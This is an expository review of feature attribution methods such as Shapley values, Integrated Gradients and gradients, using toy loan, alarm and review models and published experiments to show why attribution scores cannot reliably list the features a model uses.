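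Combining the methods doesn't always reveal every feature the model uses. For this applicant, the gradient and the Shapley values together pick out all five features in use. But an otherwise identical applicant with no savings would also score 60, and all five methods would give savings 0. Because of the guarantor, small changes in savings wouldn't affect the score, so the gradient would be 0. The other four methods would compare savings of 0 with a baseline of 0.

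The axioms behind these methods allow a feature to score zero even when it affects the model's output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) includes the "dummy" axiom, which requires a score of zero for any input that has no effect on the function. The nearest thing to a converse is an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(a), which requires a non-zero score for a feature if it is the only one that differs between the input and the baseline, and the outputs differ. This axiom rarely applies to real applicants, because they usually differ from the baseline in more than one feature.

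On larger models, the methods also rank features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and others, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Estimation error may explain some of these differences, but the loan scores are exact and still differ.

### Compared with whom

The zeros in the Shapley column are partly due to the choice of baseline. Here are the Shapley values for the same applicant with four different baselines.

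| Baseline | Its score | I | S | G | P | R | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good income, otherwise zeros | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed postcode, otherwise zeros | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud flag, otherwise zeros | −60 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

When the applicant is compared with another high earner, income contributes nothing and postcode accounts for a 10-point loss. The applicant's clean record becomes the biggest influence when the comparison is with someone who has a fraud flag. Each row correctly divides up a different quantity. The first accounts for the difference between this applicant's score of 60 and a score of 0, and the last for the difference between 60 and −60.

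Shapley values with a fixed baseline and Integrated Gradients both give a score of 0 to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, however much the model depends on that feature. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-black image as the baseline because the network's output for it is close to zero, so the scores sum to roughly the output for the input image. With this baseline, a pixel that is black in the input always scores 0, even if the network relies on its being black.

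### What stands in for a missing feature

A baseline is one way to "remove" a feature. Another is to average the output over many possible values of the feature. The marginal average uses values from the whole population, while the conditional average uses only values from people who match the applicant on the features still present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average but then approximate it by treating the features as independent, which turns it into the marginal average.

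The choice between the marginal and conditional averages can decide whether an unused feature gets credit. If half of all applicants have a good income, and exactly those applicants filled in the newer form, the 50I term averages 25 points over the population. Under the marginal average, learning that an applicant used the newer form doesn't change the term's expected value, while learning that the applicant has a good income raises it from 25 to 50. Income therefore gets 25 points and the form version gets 0. Under the conditional average, knowing the form version is enough to know the income, so whichever feature is learned first raises the expected value by 25 points and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 12.5 points.

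The conditional version therefore measures what we can infer about the output from a feature, including through what we can infer about other features. The marginal version measures how the model uses the value itself, which is closer to the auditor's concern. According to Sarpong and Commey, Kernel SHAP uses the marginal average by default, while TreeSHAP offers both the marginal average and an approximation of the conditional average based on the training data. Two charts labelled "SHAP" can therefore differ on whether the form version matters.

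Like single baselines, the marginal average runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. The model's response to such inputs can have little to do with the feature under test. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels as containing a tumour. Blacking out parts of the scan away from the tumour changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still fully visible. An attribution method that relies on such masked copies would score those irrelevant patches as supporting the diagnosis. Sridhar and colleagues reduce the distortion by fitting a small correction to the classifier's outputs on masked images, so that they better match its outputs on whole images. The scores then describe the corrected classifier, which differs slightly from the one the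 hospital would use.

Text has the same problem. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) imagine a language model trained to rate single words as positive or negative, and an explanation method that replaces each word with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in training for the task, so the model's rating of it depends largely on the random weights the model started with, and that rating affects every score. They suggest also training the model on inputs with most of the words masked, and report that this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

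Removing features can mislead us even when we know the model's rules. Camburu and colleagues describe a rule-based model that rates the smell of a beer by attaching each descriptive word to the nearest aspect of the beer. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" it returns −0.3, its score for "peculiar". But if we delete "Tastes", "horrible" attaches to the smell and the rating falls to −1. The Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, twice the size of the Shapley value of "peculiar", although the rating of the original sentence came from "peculiar" alone.

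### Averages over many applicants

Firms often want one ranking of features for the whole model, and a common way to get it is to average the absolute value of each feature's score over many people. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the mean absolute SHAP value as an example. This measure favours features that often matter a little over features that matter a lot but only rarely.

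Suppose 1% of applicants have a fraud flag, independently of everything else, and that the same population serves as the baseline, with marginal averages. The flag enters the formula as a separate term, so its Shapley value is −60(R − 0.01). Someone without a flag gets +0.6 and someone with one gets −59.4. The mean absolute value is

0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 59.4 = 1.188

or about 1.2 points, for a feature that takes 60 points from anyone who has it.

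Suppose also that half of applicants have a good income and a fifth live in the listed postcodes, independently of each other. Take a high earner in a listed postcode. If postcode comes before income in the order, income still has its average value of 0.5, so the gain of 10 points and the expected loss of 10 cancel. If postcode comes after income, it lowers the score by 10 points, but the baseline already includes 2 points of that loss because a fifth of the population lives there, so the change is −8. The average over the two orders is −4. High earners elsewhere get +1, and for low earners the signs are reversed. The mean absolute value is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The postcode would rank above the fraud flag, although it never moves a score by more than 10 points.

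A population baseline does distinguish the flag from the form version, giving the flag a score of 1.2 and the form version 0. But software often uses a sample of the population instead, and a random sample of 100 applicants has a 37% chance of containing no flags. With such a sample as the baseline, the flag also gets a score of exactly 0 for every applicant without one.

### More than one correct explanation

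Ablation, Shapley values and similar methods give each feature a score, while other methods return a short list of features that is enough to produce the output. Camburu and colleagues compare Shapley values with minimal sufficient sets on a toy model that rates film reviews. The model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

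For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the model returns 0.7. The word "nice" alone would produce the same rating, so the minimal set is {nice}. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" alone would produce 0.6. Both explanations are correct. The minimal set describes the rule that fired. The Shapley values also reflect what the model would have done without "nice", but a reader can't tell from them whether the rating needed both words or just one.

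The two kinds of explanation differ on which words matter in "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good". The rating is 0.9 and the minimal set is {very, good}. The Shapley values are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice" has about three times the Shapley value of "very" but is not in the minimal set.

Camburu and colleagues test sufficiency by deleting the other words. This test is weaker than the definition used for the loan decision, which lets the other features take any value. Under that definition, "nice" would not be sufficient, because adding "very good" to the review would change the rating.

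One prediction can also have several minimal sets. In another of their examples, a model rates the taste of a beer at 0.6 if the review calls it good or refreshing. For "Tastes good, refreshing", both {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} are minimal and sufficient. Many tools that look for such sets return only one. A tool that looks for several sets with no words in common would also miss the second set, because both contain "Tastes". The user could then see a list that omits "refreshing", with no sign that another list was equally correct.

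Effects that cancel are hard to see in either kind of explanation. A third model adds up separate ratings for a beer's look, smell and taste. For a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the good smell and the bad taste cancel exactly, so the minimal set is {amazing, appearance}. The Shapley values include the other words, but they are 0.15 for "smell" and only 0.03 for "taste", although the model treats the three aspects alike.

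### Complete in what sense

Papers on attribution often call a method or an explanation "complete". The word has several technical meanings, and most are much weaker than the one a reader might assume, that the method or explanation lists everything the model uses.

The most common one is the sum rule, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness and treat it as a sanity check. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) describes it as ensuring "a complete accounting" of that change. But the rule only fixes the total, not how it is divided among the features. If we gave each of the loan model's six inputs 10 points, the total would be the required 60, even though the model doesn't use one of them, the form version. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues make the same objection about images in *Soft Local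 Completeness* (2025), since a map that weights every pixel equally can be rescaled to obey the rule.

Haddad and colleagues would rather have the scores in each part of an image add up to the model's output for that part alone. This requirement is much stronger, and often no set of scores can meet it. For example, with all other inputs at 0, savings alone bring 20 points, a guarantor alone brings 20, and both together still bring 20. No pair of scores can match all three outputs. Their method therefore only tries to keep the mismatches small.

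Deletion tests measure "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness", terms familiar from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models. In Hase and colleagues' formulas, both measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer drops when the tester removes words. For sufficiency, the tester keeps only the words the explanation picked out, and a small drop is good. For comprehensiveness, the tester removes those words, and a large drop is good. Each score is an average over selections of several sizes, from 5% to 50% of the words.

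We can apply both tests to one list for the loan, {income, savings, guarantor}, using the score in place of confidence. Removing all three features leaves 10 points, so comprehensiveness is a drop of 50 out of 60. Keeping only those three gives 70, so sufficiency is a drop of −10, which counts as better than no drop. Adding postcode to the list improves comprehensiveness to 60 but worsens sufficiency to 0, so the tests conflict on whether to include a feature that the model uses. Adding the fraud flag or the form version changes neither result. A good result on both tests shows that a list captures most of what produced this output, but not that the list is complete or that the model uses everything on it.

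Caraker and colleagues call a ranking complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, and they distinguish this from the sum rule in a footnote. The Shapley ranking for the loan is incomplete in this sense, because savings and guarantor tie at 10 and three other features tie at 0. Breaking the ties at random would make it complete, and might well put the form version above the fraud flag. The resulting ranking would include every feature without showing which ones the model uses.

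*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives attribution the meaning closest to an account of what the model uses. A set of attributed features is complete if it includes every feature the model uses for its predictions, and sound if it includes no others. A set that is both complete and sound would be exactly what the auditor wants, provided it covered every possible applicant and not just those in a dataset.

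But Li and colleagues point out that nobody can know the true set without already understanding the model fully, so they measure completeness indirectly. They remove every feature whose score is above some threshold and see how far the model's accuracy falls. The further it falls, the more complete they judge the method to be. This test can rank methods, but it can't show that any of them found the whole set. If a method overlooked the fraud flag, which can change the decision for at most 1% of applicants, the drop in accuracy would be almost the same as if the method had found it.

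## Why attribution scores cannot serve as a list of the features used

People who read attribution scores as a list of the features a model uses assume that the model uses a feature if and only if its score isn't zero, and that it relies more on features with larger scores. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine. Liu and others wanted to know which eligibility criteria a cancer trial could drop without changing its hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. They assumed that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the ratio.

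If a feature never changes the output, its exact Shapley value is 0 under a fixed baseline or the marginal average, and so is its exact Integrated Gradients score. A non-zero exact score from one of these methods therefore proves that the model depends on the feature for some input. The conditional average, however, can give a non-zero score to a feature the model ignores, as it did when it gave 12.5 points to a form version. An estimate from a limited sample can also be non-zero by chance.

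The rest of the inference fails because the loan model uses both the postcode and the fraud flag, even though both had a Shapley value of 0. A defender of the inference could argue that this is an accident of a toy example and that a better way of reading the scores might avoid it.

### Models that share a score and behave differently

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, however we read the scores, we cannot reliably determine from them how the output would respond if one feature moved by up to a distance δ from its current value and all the others stayed the same. An applicant who wonders whether a pay rise would help is asking this question about income, and a radiologist who worries that a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray is asking it about the watermark's pixels.

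The theorem has four premises.

- The scores obey the sum rule, with the average output over the baseline if the baseline is a set of inputs.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The baseline includes some values of the feature that lie outside the neighbourhood in question. A single training example far enough away is sufficient.
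- The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever behaviour we choose inside the neighbourhood, the class includes models that behave like that inside it and follow straight lines outside it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two premises under mild conditions. Sufficiently large ReLU networks satisfy the last because they can reproduce any continuous piecewise linear function.

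When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the first two premises fix every score. A feature's score is the value of its function at the present input minus that function's average over the baseline. The score therefore depends heavily on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the present input, and does not depend on the slope at the present input.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone. The applicant earns £40,000, the baseline is someone who earns £10,000, and the applicant wants to know what their score would be at incomes from £30,000 to £50,000. Here are four possible models, each following straight lines between the outputs shown.

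| Model | Output at £10,000 | At £30,000 | At £40,000 | At £50,000 | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With one feature, the sum rule alone determines the score, which is the output at £40,000 minus the output at £10,000. A £10,000 pay rise doesn't change the output under A, raises it by 10 points under B and lowers it by 10 points under C, but income scores 0 in all three. Under D, income scores 50 even though the pay rise doesn't change the output.

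Now suppose the applicant has some rule for turning the score into a verdict on whether the output would react to a change in income. The rule can be anything, and it can include a coin toss. Its sensitivity is its chance of correctly answering "yes", measured on the reacting model where it does worst. Its specificity is its chance of correctly answering "no", measured on the non-reacting model where it does worst. Models A and B both produce a score of 0, so the rule has to treat them alike. If it answers "yes" to a score of 0 with probability h, its sensitivity is at most h, because of B, and its specificity is at most 1 − h, because of A. So

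specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is the theorem's conclusion. Somebody who ignores the model and answers "yes" with probability h gets exactly this trade-off. The same argument with B and C shows that the score can't reliably show whether income should go up or down.

The general proof by Bilodeau and colleagues works the same way. They choose any two behaviours inside the neighbourhood, extend each outside it with a straight line, and solve for the slope that gives the feature whatever score they want. They can do this for several features at once, and they report that limiting how steep the model can be doesn't prevent it.

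The auditor instead wants to know whether the model uses income anywhere. The rule "used if the score isn't zero" would never wrongly flag model A, so its specificity is 1. But it would miss B and C, so its worst-case sensitivity is 0, and the two still add up to no more than 1. A chart can therefore prove that a feature belongs on the list but can't rule one out.

The theorem doesn't cover every model and method. If the lender is known to use a weighted sum, SHAP and Integrated Gradients recover each feature's effect exactly. The proof covers SHAP only with the marginal average. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional average but leave it to future work. The proof also requires features that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply directly to the yes-or-no loan model.

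The gradient also avoids this problem, at least for small changes. At £40,000 the slopes of the four models, in points per thousand pounds, are 0, 1, −1 and 0, which gives the correct answer to the applicant's question each time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output reacts noticeably to a change within a small enough neighbourhood of the input. It does not help with larger changes, because a model can be flat at the current input and steep a short distance away.

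The theorem is about guarantees, and a method without one could still be right most of the time, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average error rate. In one simple example, the model is f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, and the input to explain is x = 1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.5, the score is 0.5a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The slope is positive when a exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only when a exceeds 2, so the score has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 2, which happens about 29% of the time. For models of this kind in general, they find an error rate between a quarter and a half.

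### Tests on trained networks

Real networks are trained, and training might favour models whose scores are informative. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone), and three were sets of small images. For 20 test examples from each dataset, they computed scores with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input.

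The researchers established the right answers by running the networks directly. For each feature of an example, they made 20 copies that differed only in that feature, with values spread over 10% of its range on either side of the original. One task was to say whether raising or lowering the feature led to a higher average output. The other was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They tried 40 cut-offs for reading the scores, so a poor choice of cut-off can't explain a bad result.

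SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. For Integrated Gradients, using each feature's minimum as the baseline generally worked better than using zeros, though both were often near chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tables, perhaps because the networks there had learned fairly simple functions. On the images, every method performed close to chance.

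The image results are harder to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels at a time, while the SHAP software estimated its scores by masking whole groups of pixels. Few people would use a chart of these scores to learn about a single pixel.

Both tasks concern small changes, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far away. The scores can be correct for that comparison and still fail these tests. But people do use the scores for such tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two papers that used them to identify which features to adjust to make outcomes fairer.

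### The highest score for a feature that didn't matter

The inference also assumes that larger scores mean heavier use. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, tested this on small models with yes-or-no features, where they could check every possible input. They first compared the SHAP software's scores with exact Shapley values and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. They then compared the exact values with relevance, where a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and found mismatches there too.

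Huang and Marques-Silva's later paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, presents the most striking case as a truth table. We can think of it as an alarm with three sensors and a power switch. The alarm sounds if the power is on and exactly two sensors are triggered. Suppose the power is on, all three sensors are triggered, and the alarm is silent.

The three triggered sensors guarantee silence whether the power is on or off. No set of facts that leaves out a sensor guarantees it, because with the power on and two sensors triggered, the alarm would sound if the third were not triggered. The three sensors are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and the power switch is irrelevant to this result.

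To calculate the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva average over all inputs that share the known features, treating each input as equally likely. The value of a set of known features is then the chance that the alarm sounds given those features.

| Sensors known to be triggered | Chance if the power is unknown | Chance if the power is on | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
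| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order of the four features, the power switch is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three sensors. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of the last column, 11/64, or about 0.17. The scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, so the three sensors share −23/64, or about −0.12 each. The irrelevant switch has the largest score. Its positive sign is also odd, because it means the switch counts as pushing towards an alarm that didn't sound.

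The opposite error occurs in a model with three features whose output equals x₁ if x₃ is 0 and x₂ if x₃ is 1. Suppose all three features are 1, so the output is 1. Both {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} are minimal sufficient sets, so x₃ is relevant. Learning the value of x₃ doesn't change the expected output if we know neither or both of the other features. It lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2 if we know only x₁, and raises it from 3/4 to 1 if we know only x₂. These two effects cancel, so the Shapley value of x₃ is 0.

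These examples show different problems with the chart. The alarm uses its power switch, since with exactly two sensors triggered, it sounds only if the power is on. An auditor who listed the switch as a feature in use because of its score of 0.17 would be right, but would be wrong to infer from its first place in the ranking that the switch influenced this silence most. In the selector model, an auditor relying on the scores would omit a feature that the model uses and that matters to this result.

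### How far the counterexamples reach

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the scores measure what they are defined to measure. When we don't know the state of the sensors, learning that the power is on doubles the chance of an alarm. The scores average such changes, while relevance is about what guarantees a result, and it isn't obvious that the two should agree.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) take up this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They argue that a feature that never helps to keep or change a decision should get no importance. They also prove that an adversarial example (here, an altered input that gets a different decision) never changes an irrelevant feature if it contains no unnecessary changes. For example, resetting one sensor is enough to make the silent alarm sound, without anyone touching the power switch.

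This makes relevance easier to appreciate, but it isn't independent evidence that relevance is the right standard, because the sets of changes that reverse a decision are mathematically linked to the sets of values that guarantee it. Relevance also ignores how likely an input is, so a feature can be relevant solely because of a combination of values that no applicant would ever have.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a model in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. They also give a lower bound on the number of models for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. With five yes-or-no features, the bound is 15 out of about 4.3 billion possible models. They call their bounds loose, and the true number is probably far higher, but the proof doesn't show that a lender is likely to have such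 a model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* discloses that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did not accept it in 2023. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* extends the argument to features and outputs with more than two values, and to publicly available decision trees.

Another reply is that the Shapley formula is being applied to the wrong quantity, and that we can choose a better one. In the first of the three papers, Huang and Marques-Silva already define a suitable function, which equals 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it isn't. Suppose we put that function into the Shapley formula in place of the average output. A feature's score then depends only on the orders in which adding it makes the set sufficient. An irrelevant feature never does this, so its score is always 0. A relevant feature does it in at least one order,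 and adding it never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so its score is always positive.

This removes both errors. In the alarm example, each sensor gets 1/3 and the power switch gets 0. In the selector example, x₂ gets 2/3 and the other two features get 1/6 each.

We can do the same with the loan. Its minimal sufficient sets were {income, savings, fraud flag} and {income, guarantor, fraud flag}.

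| Feature | Shapley value of the score, zero baseline | Shapley value of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 5/12 |
| Savings | 10 | 1/12 |
| Guarantor | 10 | 1/12 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud flag | 0 | 5/12 |
| Form version | 0 | 0 |

The corrected scores recover the fraud flag, which now ranks equal with income. But the postcode, though irrelevant only to this applicant's approval, still gets 0, the same score as the form version, so the auditor can't conclude from a 0 that the whole model ignores a feature. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure that respects relevance, based on listing every minimal sufficient set, but acknowledge that it would be difficult to compute for complex models.

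### Rankings that change on retraining

Lenders also retrain their models, and a feature ranking that changes each time is a poor guide to what "the lender's model" relies on. Features that carry nearly the same information are the most likely to swap places, because a model can predict about equally well by relying on either.

Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, study this in a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They accept that SHAP computes correct values for each model, and ask whether one ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts the features in the order of their scores in the model. A stable ranking stays the same for every retrained model. A complete ranking, in their sense, puts every pair of features in a definite order.

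They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose one training run produces a model in which income scores higher than the debt-to-income ratio, and another produces a model in which it scores lower. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models. A ranking that does both is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

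This is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two models exist. If two models disagree, a single ranking can't match both. The interesting claims are about how often and how badly models disagree, and they rest on further axioms. Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This check shows that the theorems follow from the axioms, but not whether the axioms describe real models.

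Two of the axioms look doubtful. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model's decision trees split on it. When Caraker and colleagues tested this on medical data, the ratio of importance to number of splits varied by about 35% for trees with a single split and 66% for trees six levels deep. The other is a pair of formulas for how many splits each correlated feature gets when a model builds its trees one after another. According to these formulas, in a group with correlation ρ, the feature that the model happens to pick first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as any other.

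At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues, the ratio was 1.99 for single-split trees, 1.30 for trees three levels deep and 1.90 for trees six levels deep. The formulas were derived for two competing features and don't extend well to larger groups. For five features with a correlation of 0.5, they imply about 2.3 splits per tree, even when each tree has only one split. Caraker and colleagues describe these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, which seems about right.

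Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a standard breast-cancer dataset and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. The order of two tumour-size measurements, which had a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%, where 50% would mean the order was random. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped only 2% of the time. Using different test data for each model caused some of the instability. With one fixed test set, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102, out of 435.

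Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each, and found instability in 52 of them, or 68%. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. A dataset with many features can easily meet this criterion because it can contain hundreds of such pairs. The share of unstable datasets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with more. Their introduction says that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey didn't measure that, since the unstable pair could be near the bottom of the ranking. They also give two different figures, 60% and 32%, for the survey's power to detect instability.

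Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In data on about 32,600 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, three pairs of features were correlated, but none of the pairs swapped ranks, because one feature in each was clearly more important. When the training software used all the data every time instead of random samples, all 50 models had identical rankings.

These rankings are averages over many people, but the reasons given to individuals can also change. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 declined applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. The data were artificial and the correlations deliberate, so this figure is not an estimate for real lenders.

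The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP values over many retrained models, ideally at least 25, and to treat features with indistinguishable averages as tied. For the two tumour measurements, the flip rate was still 30% with averages of 25 models and reached zero only with 50, which was every model trained.

An averaged ranking may be a reasonable summary of what models trained on this data tend to rely on, but it is worse as a list of the features one model uses. Some training methods tend to keep one of two nearly identical features and give the other a weight of zero. If different runs keep different ones, the average gives credit to both, though the lender's model uses only one. The true list of features in use would also change from one model to the next, and should, because the models themselves differ.

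The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about what follows when an attribution method satisfies both the sum rule and linearity, as SHAP does. This preprint wrongly presents it as a proof that no method can have both properties.

### Scores for groups of features

Some of these problems come from giving each feature a separate score. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that the order of features within a correlated group flipped in 48% of comparisons between models, while the order of features from different groups flipped in under 2%. They recommend reporting one total for the group and treating its members as interchangeable. For the loan, the report would give 20 points to "savings or a guarantor", which is easier to justify than 10 points for each.

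Scoring features in groups can also remove an error that no set of individual scores can avoid. Suppose a model multiplies ten yes-or-no features, so it outputs 1 only if all ten are 1. With a baseline of zeros, each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/10. The scores of nine features add up to 0.9, but the model outputs 0 without the tenth. A single score of 1 for the group of ten, counted only when all ten are present, gives the right output for every combination.

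The same approach works for any model with yes-or-no features, if we allow enough groups. The scores below are for the loan applicant, with a baseline of zeros.

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Income | 50 |
| Savings | 20 |
| Guarantor | 20 |
| Savings and guarantor together | −20 |
| Postcode | 10 |
| Income and postcode together | −20 |

These add up to 60, and they still give the correct score if we set any of the applicant's values back to zero. For example, removing the savings removes both the 20 points and the −20, so the score stays at 60. The postcode, which had a Shapley value of 0, now has two visible effects. We also no longer need a convention to divide credit between savings and the guarantor.

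The fraud flag is still missing because it has the same value for the applicant and the baseline. Grouping features helps when effects cancel or overlap, but it can't show what the model does with values outside the comparison.

Adding up ordinary scores within a group doesn't avoid the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues either. Their construction can give every feature in the group any chosen score, so it can also set the group's total.

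The number of groups is also a problem. Six features form 63 groups, and 30 form more than a billion, so a usable method has to select a few, and a feature may be missing because of that selection. A coarse group can hide the fact that the model ignores one of its features. If a chart combined income with the form version and gave the pair 50 points, the total would be correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the lender considers which form people fill in.

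## Experiments on models known to use a planted feature

Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, ran existing trained networks to see how they responded. Other researchers decide beforehand what a model will depend on. They plant a feature that gives away the answer in the training data, train a model on that data, check that the model relies on the feature, and then test whether an explanation reveals the feature.

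*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the kind of accident these experiments imitate. A developer trains a network to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The cancer centre has more cancer cases and prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, so the network can learn to rely on the timestamp. Measuring accuracy may not expose this because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test data often contain the same accidental patterns as training data, and a model that relies on them keeps scoring well. A developer who suspects the timestamp can add it to some images and see whether the output changes. Otherwise, the developer has to hope that it stands out in a heatmap, which colours each pixel by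 its attribution score.

### Checking that the model relies on the planted feature

A model may not use a planted feature, even one that predicts the answer perfectly. Zhou and colleagues criticise a 2020 experiment with photos of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. Its researchers assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it was highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. An explanation that highlighted the animal could therefore have been right.

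In their own method, they keep each photo's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so at r = 0.5 the label is unrelated to the animal in the photo. They then add a mark, such as a watermark, to every photo with one of the two labels. A network that still predicts the labels well must be using the mark.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) test whether a trained model uses a planted mark. They take images that lack the mark and that the model doesn't assign to the marked class, add the mark, and count how many the model then assigns to that class. They call the model spurious if more than 85% switch, and normal if fewer than 10% switch for every mark and every class.

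Each image whose predicted class changes proves that the model depends on the mark. But a model labeled "normal" may still use the mark a little. For example, a model that changed its answer for one image in twenty would still be labeled normal.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. As the planted feature, they used a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class.

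They tested four attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. They compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity, where they counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They based three measures on this index.

- *Known-signal detection* compares a spurious model's heatmap, for an image with the mark, with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the mark. A high score is good.
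- *Cause for concern* compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal model for images without the mark. A high score is bad, because a developer who looks only at such images would see nothing unusual.
- *False alarm* compares the heatmaps of the two models for images with the mark. A high score is bad here too. In a variant, the normal model's heatmap is compared with the ideal one.

These are the results for the hand X-rays.

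| Measure | Mark | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known-signal detection | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
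| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Normal model against the ideal | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the tag was in the image and the model relied on it, the heatmaps highlighted it. None of the methods highlighted the blur, even though the models relied on it just as heavily. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm that a model uses a suspected feature if the feature is visible.

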